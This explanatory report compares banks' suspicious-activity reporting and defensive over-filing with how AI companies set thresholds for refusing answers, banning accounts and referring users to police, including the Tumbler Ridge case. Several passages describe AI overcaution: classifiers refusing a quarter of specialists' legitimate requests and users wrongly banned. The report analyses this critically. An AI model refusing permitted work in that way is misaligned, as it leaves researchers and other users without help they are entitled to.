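TD Bank also avoided monitoring changes that would produce more alerts. At one meeting about its rules for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would reduce false positives or leave them the same. Staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. A later review found that adding every high-risk country to the rules for cash machines would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. When tuning its rules, the bank focused on the share of alerts that led to SARs and on reducing false positives. A 2017 review advised it to pay attention to "capturing true positives" as well.

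The bank still couldn't keep up with its alerts. In 2018, more than 70,000 were overdue, and analysts reviewed fewer than 60% of alerts on time. Managers who looked only at this backlog might have concluded that the software was too sensitive. When the bank later tested a new system with wider coverage, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff.

TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN also imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

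Both cases show that a bank can have few alerts because its detection is poor rather than because its customers are honest. They don't show how common this is, because regulators choose the worst failures to punish and, as far as Baer knew, had never punished a bank for reporting too much.

AI companies can also leave gaps in coverage, as Anthropic did when it ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. The main chatbot's refusal rate doesn't show how much misuse passes through products or user groups that aren't covered. To find such gaps, a company would have to list everything it runs and check which classifiers cover each item.

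### What higher dollar thresholds would change

Governments also set reporting thresholds, in dollar amounts. Banks filed nearly 14 million cash reports in 2018. According to the FinCEN analysis that GAO published, doubling the $10,000 threshold would have cut that number by 65%, or about nine million. A threshold of $30,000 would have removed 81% of the reports. The original 1970 threshold, adjusted for inflation, would have been $61,276 in 2018 and would have removed 94%.

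Doubling the $5,000 threshold would have cut banks' SARs by 21%, or about 200,000 reports. The actual fall might have been smaller, because banks can choose to file below the threshold. They did so more than 44,000 times in 2018, and industry groups told GAO that banks do this partly because it carries no risk.

These figures count reports but don't show how many useful ones would disappear. In the cost formula, the amount of money mainly indicates how serious a miss would be, not how likely a crime is. It is a fair guide to seriousness for some tax evasion or fraud, where $50,000 usually does more damage than $5,000, but a poor one for terrorism, as D'Antuono's examples showed, and for human trafficking. Investigators told GAO that the nature of the activity can matter more than the sum.

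They also said that higher cash limits would let criminals launder more money without a report. Some thought the $10,000 limit might have become more useful over time, because a large cash deposit stands out more as most people switch to electronic payments. In GAO's survey of staff at six federal agencies, an estimated 72% had used SARs between 2015 and 2018, and 47% said they could not have obtained the information in bank reports elsewhere. But one official told GAO that he usually searched only for sums above the SAR threshold, so raising it might not affect him.

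Raising reporting thresholds might save banks only a modest amount. Cash reports made up an average of 3% of direct compliance costs at the 11 banks GAO studied, compared with 25% for finding, investigating and reporting suspicious activity. Three of the six industry groups GAO interviewed did not expect a higher threshold for suspicious activity reports to save much, partly because banks would still have to monitor transactions and investigate alerts.

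Five of the six groups also supported shorter reports on structuring, which made up 28% of banks' SARs in 2018. Officials at three of four law enforcement agencies agreed that these reports may need less detail. Shorter reports would reduce the cost of each false alarm, which would weaken the case for raising the threshold.

Dollar thresholds can also vary from place to place. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported in September that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000. A lower limit makes sense where laundering is more common, because more of the extra reports will involve actual laundering. FinCEN doesn't always lower its limits. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported that the agency had withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying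 information on much smaller international transfers.

AI companies can't base thresholds on dollar amounts, but they can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. They may be justified in refusing a request for help with a nerve agent at a much lower probability of misuse than a request for help with a phishing email, because a miss would do far more damage.

### What false alarms cost people

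Bank monitoring hurts some customers who never trigger an alert. GAO found that ten of the 11 banks had tried to reduce compliance costs by not offering certain risky services or avoiding certain customers and places. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, such as the firms that migrants use to send money home. One credit union accepted them but charged a monthly fee to cover monitoring. A small community bank decided not to open a branch near a college because of the risk and expense of monitoring its many international students.

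GAO's figures are from 2018 and cover 11 banks that don't represent the whole industry, but they show a harm that false-positive rates can't measure. If a bank never builds a branch, a student who would have opened an account there doesn't appear in anyone's data.

Banks can also avoid trouble by closing accounts. Baer said that a bank could write a long report on a risky customer and still be criticized for not fully explaining why it had kept the account. In its order against TD Bank, FinCEN pointed to gentler measures, such as closer monitoring or limits on what the customer can do. TD Bank had no process for applying such limits to customers it had reported. It either left an account alone or began to close it, and closing took so long that customers awaiting closure received more than $5 billion between 2018 and 2021. Limits could have reduced the risk at once and done less harm to customers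 the bank had wrongly suspected.

Wrongly banned AI users also lose a service they may rely on for work. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, about 230 a day, but the figure doesn't show how long those users waited or what work they lost. They could at least appeal, whereas a bank customer may never learn that the bank filed a report about them.

Refused work is harder to count, because the same 0.05% refusal rate could include a student who asks something else and a biologist who has to abandon an experiment. Security testers face this problem too, since they may need the same code as attackers. In the earlier example, the classifier refused a quarter of specialists' requests, so a toxicologist who made 20 requests a day would get five refusals. If each took ten minutes to work around, the toxicologist would lose 50 minutes a day.

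### Different thresholds for different actions

Each action needs its own threshold because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A mistaken review takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a mistaken report to the police could bring officers to an innocent person's door. The table applies the cost formula to four actions, using invented costs and assuming that each action would prevent 999 units of harm.

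| Action | Cost if the user is harmless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Send the exchange to a reviewer | 1 | 0.1% |
| Block the answer | 5 | 0.5% |
| Ban the account | 50 | 4.8% |
| Report the user to the police | 1,000 | 50% |

Suppose a classifier estimates a 1% chance that an exchange is misuse. Given these costs, the company should block the answer and ask a person to review the exchange, but it should not ban anyone yet. Suppose also that the reviewer, as in the earlier example, recognizes 90% of misuse and wrongly confirms 1% of harmless exchanges. If the reviewer confirms the suspicion, the probability rises to about 48%, which is well above the threshold for a ban but just below the threshold for a report to the police. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the probability drops to about 0.1%, and the company should let the user have the answer. As before, this assumes that the reviewer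 doesn't just repeat the classifier's mistakes.

The actions also differ in how much harm they prevent. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon can prevent most of the harm if the user has nowhere else to learn it. A ban is less effective against people who can open a new account. If it prevents only a fifth of the harm, the threshold for a ban rises from 4.8% to 20%. The police may be able to stop an attack that no refusal would affect. If such an attack would do ten times as much harm as the table assumes, the threshold for reporting falls from 50% to about 9%. The right threshold for reporting a user to the police therefore depends on how serious the danger is.

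Anthropic's cascade follows part of this logic. It uses a low threshold for escalating an exchange and a much stricter one for refusing it. In one version, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from the company's own tests.

### Verified access for researchers

An AI company can find out more about its users instead of changing its classifier. It could check the identity and employer of people who need help with dangerous biology or computer security, then let those who pass ask questions it would refuse from others. Verification separates users into groups with different base rates of misuse, so the probability that a flag indicates misuse depends on which group the user is in.

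In the earlier example of ten million exchanges, the better classifier raised about 5,000 false flags and 90 correct ones, so its precision was 1.8%. Suppose 3,000 of the false flags came from researchers who would pass verification, and so did one of the correct flags, perhaps through a stolen account.

| Group | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
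| Verified researchers | 1 | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| All other users | 89 | 2,000 | 4.3% |

Without verification, a flagged request has a 1.8% chance of being misuse. That is above the 0.5% threshold for blocking, so the company would refuse all 5,090 flagged requests. With verification, the company could answer the verified researchers and still refuse everyone else. That would remove 60% of the false refusals and let through one more case of misuse, with no improvement to the classifier. There is also a case for a higher blocking threshold for researchers, because refusing them is more likely to interrupt valuable work, although a trained biologist who did mean harm could be unusually dangerous.

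The benefit would shrink if criminals learned to get verified accounts. If ten of the correct flags came from verified users instead of one, the precision of flags on that group would rise to 0.3%. Given the costs above, that is still too low for blocking but high enough for human review. A company should therefore keep monitoring verified users and have people review their flags, even if it no longer refuses their requests automatically.

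Verification can make things worse for honest people who don't have it, such as students, independent researchers, and scientists whose employers the company can't easily check. Once the verified researchers leave the general group, a flag on anyone who remains is more than twice as likely to be right. The company might then treat an unverified student's question about toxins more harshly, much as banks avoid whole groups of customers because some of them are risky.

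Banks have also had trouble making the process work in practice. U.S. Bank left customers' occupations and countries of citizenship out of its risk ratings, according to FinCEN. In 2019 TD Bank discovered 1.6 million customers it had never rated for risk. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk, but a committee of senior executives recommended against a special effort to rate them, partly because it would compete with other projects for staff.

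## Whether penalties for missed cases make reports worse

U.S. Bank and TD Bank paid large fines for missing suspicious activity. Such fines push other banks to look harder, but also give them a reason to report customers they barely suspect. Takáts uses a model to show when the second effect outweighs the first.

### A single transfer in the model

Takáts starts with one money transfer, which is money laundering with probability α, the base rate. A bank can pay a cost m to monitor the transfer. It then sees a signal, which is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is right with probability δ, whether the transfer is laundering or legal. (He calls δ the signal's "precision", which is different from the precision of flags defined earlier.)

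The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs it c. A bank that hasn't monitored the transfer can't report it, because a SAR requires details. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based on whether the bank reported. It learns the truth about an unreported transfer with probability I₀ and about a reported one with a higher probability, I₁. If it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine F. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

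Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, so α = 0.01 and δ = 0.9. Monitoring a transfer and filing a report each cost 1 unit. Out of 100,000 transfers, the bank would see these signals:

| | High signal | Low signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legal | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

If the bank reports only the high signals, a reported transfer has an 8.3% chance of being laundering (900 out of 10,800), and an unreported one has a 1 in 892 chance, so the government can focus on the reported transfers. If the bank reports every transfer, a reported transfer has only a 1% chance of being laundering. That is the base rate, which the government already knew, so it learns nothing from the reports.

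### Fines that are too low or too high

The bank chooses the policy that costs it least. Its choice depends on the expected penalty for each laundering transfer it leaves unreported, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government finds out, or I₀ × F. The table gives the bank's total costs for the same 100,000 transfers.

| Expected penalty | No monitoring | Report high signals only | Report everything | Cheapest policy |
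|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 115,800 | 200,000 | No monitoring |
| 300 | 300,000 | 140,800 | 200,000 | Report high signals only |
| 1,500 | 1,500,000 | 260,800 | 200,000 | Report everything |

For example, if the expected penalty is 50 per missed transfer, a bank that monitors nothing misses all 1,000 laundering transfers and expects to pay 50,000. Monitoring and reporting the high signals would cost 110,800, plus 5,000 in penalties for the 100 laundering transfers that gave a low signal, so the bank spends less by not monitoring.

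Takáts calls the lowest fine that makes selective reporting worthwhile F\* and the highest F\*\*:

F\* = ([αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)] × c + m) / (αδ × I₀)

F\*\* = [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ] × c / (α(1 − δ) × I₀)

The square brackets in F\* contain the probability of a high signal, and those in F\*\* contain the probability of a low one. With the numbers above, F\* is about 123/I₀ and F\*\* is 892/I₀. If the government had a 1% chance of discovering an unreported case, the fine would have to be between about 12,300 and 89,200 units.

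The upper limit comes from applying the cost rule for thresholds to the bank, with the fine in place of the harm from laundering. Filing a report on a low-signal transfer costs 1 unit and removes a 1-in-892 chance of a penalty. Once the expected penalty is above 892 units, the bank saves money by reporting even transfers it thinks are innocent.

The lower limit depends on the assumption that monitoring a transfer costs as much as writing a report, which is unrealistic because software checks most transfers. If monitoring cost a hundredth as much as a report, the lower limit would fall from 123 to about 13. The upper limit would stay at 892, because a bank that reports everything still has to monitor.

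### What the government loses

In the model, the government investigates transfers in proportion to how likely they are to be laundering. Suppose banks report selectively and the government can find out the truth about half of the reported transfers. Unreported transfers are about 74 times less likely to be laundering, so it finds out the truth about 0.67% of those. In total, it finds out the truth about roughly 6,000 of the 100,000 transfers and catches about 451 of the 1,000 launderers.

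If the bank reports everything, the government has no reason to investigate one transfer rather than another. It again resolves 6,000 cases, now spread evenly over all the transfers, and catches 60 launderers. It would have caught the same 60 if the bank had reported nothing.

As fines increase from a low level, prosecutions therefore rise and then fall back to where they started. Takáts named this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue can fall if tax rates go too high. By his measure of social welfare, very high fines are worse than no fines, because banks pay to monitor and report while the government learns nothing. He concluded that officials who don't know the right level should risk setting fines too low rather than too high.

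That advice depends partly on a simplification. The signal in the model has only two values, so the bank jumps from reporting 11% of transfers to reporting all of them. A real bank has many degrees of suspicion and would lower its threshold gradually, so its reports would also lose value gradually.

The model also treats a report as a simple yes or no. In a real SAR, the bank explains what it saw, and it could add a score for how suspicious the activity was. If investigators could sort reports by that score, they could set the weak ones aside, and over-reporting would mostly waste the banks' time.

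Takáts also argued that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government should then investigate more, including cases that banks did not report, which raises the expected penalty even if the fine stays the same. Suppose the fine is 50,000 units, and after a terrorist attack the chance of discovering an unreported case rises from 1% to 2%. The expected penalty doubles from 500 to 1,000, which is above the upper limit, so the bank starts to report everything. He therefore argued that the larger fines after the Patriot Act were an intuitive mistake.

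### Fees for reports

Takáts's other remedy was a fee for each report. A fee of 1 unit would double the bank's cost of reporting and widen the range of fines that produce informative reports from 123–892 to 135–1,784.

In the model, the government can't fine banks for bad reports, because nobody can later reconstruct what a bank knew when it filed, so an honest mistake looks the same as a careless report. Charging a fee for reports doesn't require telling the two apart. The government could also return the fees to the banks, as long as a bank's share didn't depend on how many reports it filed.

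A fee on every report discourages the weakest reports first. At an expected penalty of 300, the bank's expected loss from not reporting a transfer is 25 units if the transfer is high-signal and about a third of a unit if it is low-signal. The bank would report selectively if each report cost it between about 0.34 and 16 units in total, so the fee wouldn't have to be exact. Above 16, the bank would stop monitoring.

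Investigators could still object that a bank might not report small transfers if it had to pay for each report. One of D'Antuono's examples was an $800 transfer to an Islamic State operative.

### What happens when reports get cheaper

The upper limit is proportional to c, so it falls as reports become cheaper to file. The table shows the range of expected penalties that produce selective reporting when monitoring still costs 1 unit.

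| Cost of a report | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 892 |
| 0.5 | 117 | 446 |
| 0.2 | 114 | 178 |
| 0.1 | 112 | 89 |

An expected penalty of 300 produces informative reports in the first two rows but makes the bank report everything in the third. In the last row, the upper limit is below the lower one, so any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. With these numbers, that happens once a report costs less than about 0.126 units.

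Takáts expected technology to make reports cheaper and recommended introducing or raising fees in response. He cited a FinCEN estimate that a compliance officer needed between half an hour and three hours to complete a SAR. If a language model could draft one that an officer checked in six minutes, a report that used to take an hour would cost a tenth as much, as in the last row of the table. The prediction that AI-written SARs would increase the number of weak reports is an inference from his model, which long predates such software, rather than an observed effect.

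AI could also make over-reporting less likely by making the signal more accurate. If δ rose from 0.9 to 0.99, half of the high-signal transfers would be laundering, and only one low-signal transfer in 9,802 would be. Even if reports cost a tenth as much as before, the upper limit would be about 980. The bank would have little reason to report transfers it thought were innocent, because it would rarely be wrong about them. Since software that only writes reports faster makes over-reporting more likely, a bank that buys it along with software that recognizes laundering better could end up with better or worse reports than before.

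Cheaper monitoring doesn't solve the problem either. It lowers the fine needed to make banks monitor transactions, but doesn't change the fine above which they report everything. If reports and monitoring both became ten times cheaper, both thresholds would fall to a tenth, and regulators would have to cut fines by a similar proportion to keep the reports as informative.

If an AI company could send referrals to the police automatically, c would be close to zero, and even a small penalty for not reporting might lead the company to send a very large number of them.

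### Defensive filing after 2001

By 2005, FinCEN was worried about defensive filing. In a passage that Takáts quotes, it wrote that institutions were becoming convinced that "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny" was to file more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious. It feared that police, regulators and intelligence agencies would suffer if the trend continued.

Several banks had recently paid millions for failing to file SARs, including AmSouth Bank ($50 million), Riggs Bank ($25 million) and Arab Bank ($24 million). FinCEN's own penalties for such failures grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Prosecutors in Mississippi had also brought a criminal case against AmSouth, which alarmed other banks because it showed how many authorities could punish them.

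The government took some steps to calm the banks. In 2005 the Justice Department changed its manual for federal prosecutors to centralize decisions about charging banks under the Bank Secrecy Act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency let the public see an internal memorandum denying that it had a "zero tolerance" policy. These steps did not reverse the growth in reports. Takáts wanted to go further and give banks with good reporting records a period in which regulators would not fine them for violations of the Act.

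Takáts also looked for the problem in national figures. Reports from depository institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. He estimated that the amount of laundering had stayed roughly constant, so a fall in crime could not easily explain the decline. Fines and reports rose and prosecutions then fell, as his model predicts when fines exceed the upper limit.

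The figures fit other explanations too. Prosecutions began to fall before the Patriot Act and before FinCEN imposed its first fines for unfiled SARs, although a broader measure of fines for money laundering had already risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001. After September 11, 2001, agencies may have moved investigators from drug money to terrorism. The count of money-laundering prosecutions also omits cases in which a SAR helped convict someone of another crime, such as fraud. The figures cover one country over eight years, with no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines. Takáts called his evidence "scattered" and offered his policies as suggestions for debate. His paper, with the line "more reports can mean less information" in its abstract, later appeared in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*.

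### Inspections in Italy

A better test compares banks that faced pressure with similar banks that did not. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) did this in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, using Italian data on inspections in 2012 and 2013. They compared banks that inspectors had visited with banks that had no inspection during that period or immediately before it.

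The pressure on these banks resembled the fine in Takáts's model. When Italian inspectors find a suspicious transaction that a bank failed to report, they ask the bank to explain and can propose a penalty if the explanation is inadequate. Inspections can also end with a letter of reprimand or an order to fix a problem.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose inspected banks went from 100 reports each to 130, while the others went from 100 to 110. The researchers would attribute 20 of the 30 extra reports to the inspections, because the other 10 would probably have appeared anyway. This method removes the effects of changes that affected all banks at once, such as a new law or a recession, and of lasting differences between banks, such as size.

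Gara and colleagues found that inspections led banks to file more reports. The increase came mainly from banks that the authorities then took some action against, and it included both high-risk and low-quality reports. They concluded that oversight had increased the amount of information without reducing its quality, contrary to the fear that banks would "cry wolf".

This is much stronger evidence about cause and effect than the American totals, but inspectors may choose banks that report unusually little, and some of those banks would have increased their reporting without a visit. The study also grouped reprimands with fines because there was too little data to separate them, so it can't show the effect of very large fines. All four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy, two of them in its financial intelligence unit, and the study evaluated inspections by both authorities.

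An increase in high-risk reports also doesn't show whether the average report got better. If a bank went from 1,000 reports with 200 high-risk ones to 1,200 with 230, investigators would gain 30 high-risk reports, but the high-risk share would fall from 20% to about 19%. A team that reads every report would have to read 200 more to find the extra 30.

The Italian result doesn't contradict Takáts's model either. When the expected penalty rises from 50 to 300 in the example above, the bank goes from filing nothing to filing 10,800 informative reports. More pressure makes reports worse only when the pressure is already near the upper limit. Italian banks in 2012 may have been well below it, while American banks may have been above it in 2005.

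### Persuasion in the Netherlands and penalties in the United States

Supervisors can also influence banks' reports without threatening larger fines. Unger and van Waarden (2009), as summarized by Gara and colleagues, compared the Netherlands with the United States after both countries moved from fixed reporting rules to a system based on banks' own assessment of risk. This should produce more informative reports, because banks can use their judgment. Unger and van Waarden found more informative reports only in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks. In the United States, where supervisors relied more on harsh sanctions, they found only an increase in the number of reports.

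This fits the theory that severe penalties prevent banks from using their judgment. But a comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of penalties, because their banks, police forces and reporting laws also differ. The comparison does show that a risk-based system can have different results in different places, and enforcement style is one plausible reason.

Gara and colleagues also cite a study of Malaysia by Pok, Omar and Sathye (2014), who found that awareness campaigns, or just giving banks evidence that the reporting system worked, could improve compliance. In a 2014 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, banks said they wanted closer relations with their regulators, including more guidance.

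Supervision can replace part of the fine in theory as well. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2009) added a supervisor to a model like Takáts's, one who can assess how much effort a bank puts into reporting and how complicated a laundering scheme was. The government can then rely less on punishing missed cases, so the best fine is lower. An inspector could, for example, excuse a bank that had monitored an account carefully but was fooled by an elaborate scheme. This works only if inspectors judge the bank's effort, and Baer said American examiners look for unfiled SARs instead.

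### Guidance to reduce unnecessary reports

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the American banking regulators tried to relieve some of this pressure by publishing answers to common questions about SARs. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, said in the announcement that the Treasury wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". According to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), the guidance clarifies existing duties and creates no new ones.

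FinCEN's new guidance, reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, explains that a deposit near $10,000 is not suspicious by itself. It also addresses activity that continues after a bank files a SAR. In October 2000 FinCEN had suggested that institutions report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. The new guidance says they don't have to review a customer after each SAR to find out whether the activity has continued, and can rely on their ordinary monitoring instead.

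Banks also don't have to document a decision not to file, according to RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Takáts's model suggests why this could matter. If filing a report costs 1 unit and writing a memo to justify not filing costs 0.6, filing costs the bank only 0.4 more than not filing. The upper limit, the expected penalty above which a bank reports everything, then falls from 892 to 357. The memo requirement would therefore make a bank with an expected penalty of 500 report everything instead of reporting selectively.

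By the same reasoning, dropping the follow-up reviews could make a bank slightly more likely to file a first report, because that report would no longer commit it to more work. Dropping them should still reduce repeat reports on the same customer.

JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* says FinCEN's guidance is meant to help institutions reduce unnecessary filings. The latest annual count of SARs covers fiscal 2025, which ended nine days before the guidance came out, so it can't show whether the guidance has had that effect. A bank might keep filing as before if it doubts that its examiners will follow the guidance.

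In September 2026, regulators also clarified in a joint statement that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). This is relevant to Court's complaint that banks must report transactions merely because they can't find an innocent explanation. An analyst who asks about a $9,200 deposit may learn that it came from the sale of a car, which corresponds to a more accurate signal in the model.

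### The proposal to limit penalties

The rules FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would change the penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, and that a program can be effective even if criminals sometimes get past it.

The proposal distinguishes between establishing an anti-money-laundering program and carrying it out. To establish one, a bank needs independent testing, staff training, a responsible officer in the United States, and policies based on an assessment of its risks. Regulators could still act against any bank that failed to establish a program. If a bank has a proper program, regulators could take enforcement or major supervisory action under the program rules only for a "significant or systemic failure"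 to carry it out, not for isolated, technical or immaterial lapses.

Before a major supervisory action, banking regulators would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice and consider its views. Examiners would be expected to respect a bank's reasonable decisions about where to use its staff, but they could check whether those decisions followed from the bank's risk assessment.

FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs" that appear to meet the requirements but don't work. Its examples of serious failures include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, and procedures that staff stop following for lack of resources. TD Bank's unmonitored checks and transfers seem to fit the first example, and U.S. Bank's shortage of investigators seems to fit the second. A bank that ignored a major change in its risks could also lose the protection, because FinCEN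 might treat its program as no longer properly established.

In Takáts's terms, the proposal lowers the expected penalty for a small lapse. That should improve reports from a bank that reports almost everything out of fear, but a bank already tempted to save money on monitoring may monitor even less. The United States has had both kinds of bank, and no single fine would have been right for both. FinCEN saw defensive filing spreading in 2005, yet TD Bank later left most of its transactions unmonitored, as though its executives thought a penalty unlikely.

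The proposal also leaves in place the separate duty to report suspicious transactions, so a bank that feared punishment for a single unfiled SAR might continue to file defensively.

### Fears of weaker supervision

Transparency International U.S.'s *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a comment on the proposal, supports the aim of more useful reports but objects to treating a drop in their number as success. A bank can cut alerts by making its monitoring less sensitive, as U.S. Bank did with its caps, by dismissing staff, or by ignoring risky customers. The group wants the final rule to say that fewer alerts or reports do not, by themselves, prove that a program works.

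Transparency International U.S. also worries about the word "systemic". A bank might monitor ordinary accounts well but do poorly with private banking for foreign officials, where corrupt money is more likely to appear. The group wants regulators to be able to treat a failure in one high-risk business as significant, and to count repeated small failures together.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security policy institute, made a related objection in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). It argued that sanctioned companies and drug cartels look for a single gap at a single bank, so they can succeed even without a systemic failure. Its example is a Chinese network that allegedly used fake companies to move $92 million through North Carolina branches of three large banks between 2022 and 2024. FDD wants regulators to be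 able to act whenever a bank's program misses a sanctioned person or a type of crime on the government's priority list.

That would restore much of the pressure the proposal is meant to remove. A bank can't know in advance which customer will turn out to work for a cartel, so if one miss is enough for a penalty, it has reason to report anyone who might. FDD also suggests showing examiners, before an examination, how often law enforcement has used the bank's SARs and whether there are signs of defensive filing. This would help because examiners could then criticize a bank for reporting too much as well as too little.

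FDD supports a larger role for FinCEN but doubts that the agency has enough staff, since it reportedly lost 11% of its workforce in a year. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, wants consultation with FinCEN to be optional (CSBS, 2026).

Large penalties have continued in the meantime. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act. In October the Treasury announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, partly for alleged sanctions violations (Appel, 2026, *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations*). The bank admitted the facts and violations in FinCEN's order. Banks that read about these cases may keep filing defensively, whatever the proposal says about minor lapses.

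The critics have gained some support. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other international bodies concluded that the United States was falling short.

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule by early December 2026. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) told banks in September how to prepare "before a final rule is issued", and Morrison Foerster described it as a proposal in late October. The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking regulators in April but proposed matching rules in July. FinCEN plans to have its final rule take effect 12 months after issuing it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so the new limits on enforcement are unlikely to apply before December 2027.

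## When AI companies should report users to the police

The law requires banks to report suspicious activity and penalizes them if they don't. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to tell the police that a user might hurt someone. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 led courts and legislators to ask whether that should continue.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a report, which Geist quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

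On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and another family member at home, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She went on to kill five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

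The parties agree on most of this but dispute how OpenAI made its decision. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the *Wall Street Journal*.

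The province also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. Nobody can establish that a call would have prevented it. Diab points out that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. Officers had answered several mental-health calls at her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized guns from the household, and the guns' owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, had petitioned to get them back.

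Given these facts, a call from OpenAI might have told the police little. Or it might have mattered more than usual, because officers could have combined it with what they knew about the guns. To prevent the shooting, the police would have had to take the report seriously, find legal grounds to act, and keep weapons away from her for about eight months.

More evidence about OpenAI's decision should soon be public. On December 3 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep all the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. Anyone using them to judge the June 2025 decision will have to set aside what Van Rootselaar wrote later on her second account, because OpenAI's staff could not have seen it at the time.

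OpenAI has already told the court, in its own defense, that ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and advised her to get professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals suggest that the safeguards often worked on individual exchanges. They also show why a company needs a rule for how many refusals should send an account to a human reviewer.

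### How OpenAI changed its standard

OpenAI's standard in 2025 required a risk to be both credible and imminent. The cost formula for thresholds includes how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, and how much of it a report would prevent, but not how imminent it is. Imminence can be a proxy for some of these factors, since people abandon many distant plans and the police can more easily justify acting against an immediate threat. But an early report gives the police more time, and strictly requiring imminence would exclude someone who was very likely to attack a school in eight months.

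In March 2026 Altman assured Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI would set up a direct line to the RCMP, Diab writes. The company would also consult privacy, mental-health and police experts about high-risk cases, and reconsider old cases under its new procedures.

OpenAI described its revised criteria for referring users to the police on April 28, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It still looked for an imminent and credible risk to others, but a user no longer had to spell out a target, a method and a time. Someone who wrote repeatedly about wanting to shoot people could qualify for referral without naming a school or a date. Trained staff would review automated flags in context.

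### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. By comparison, its reports of child sexual abuse material averaged about 63,000 a quarter in the first half of the year. The company said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories as support.

One of them concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on August 13, after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

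Going by those dates, he was arrested around June 20, so this referral came before the quarter OpenAI described. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither story shows what usually happens after a referral.

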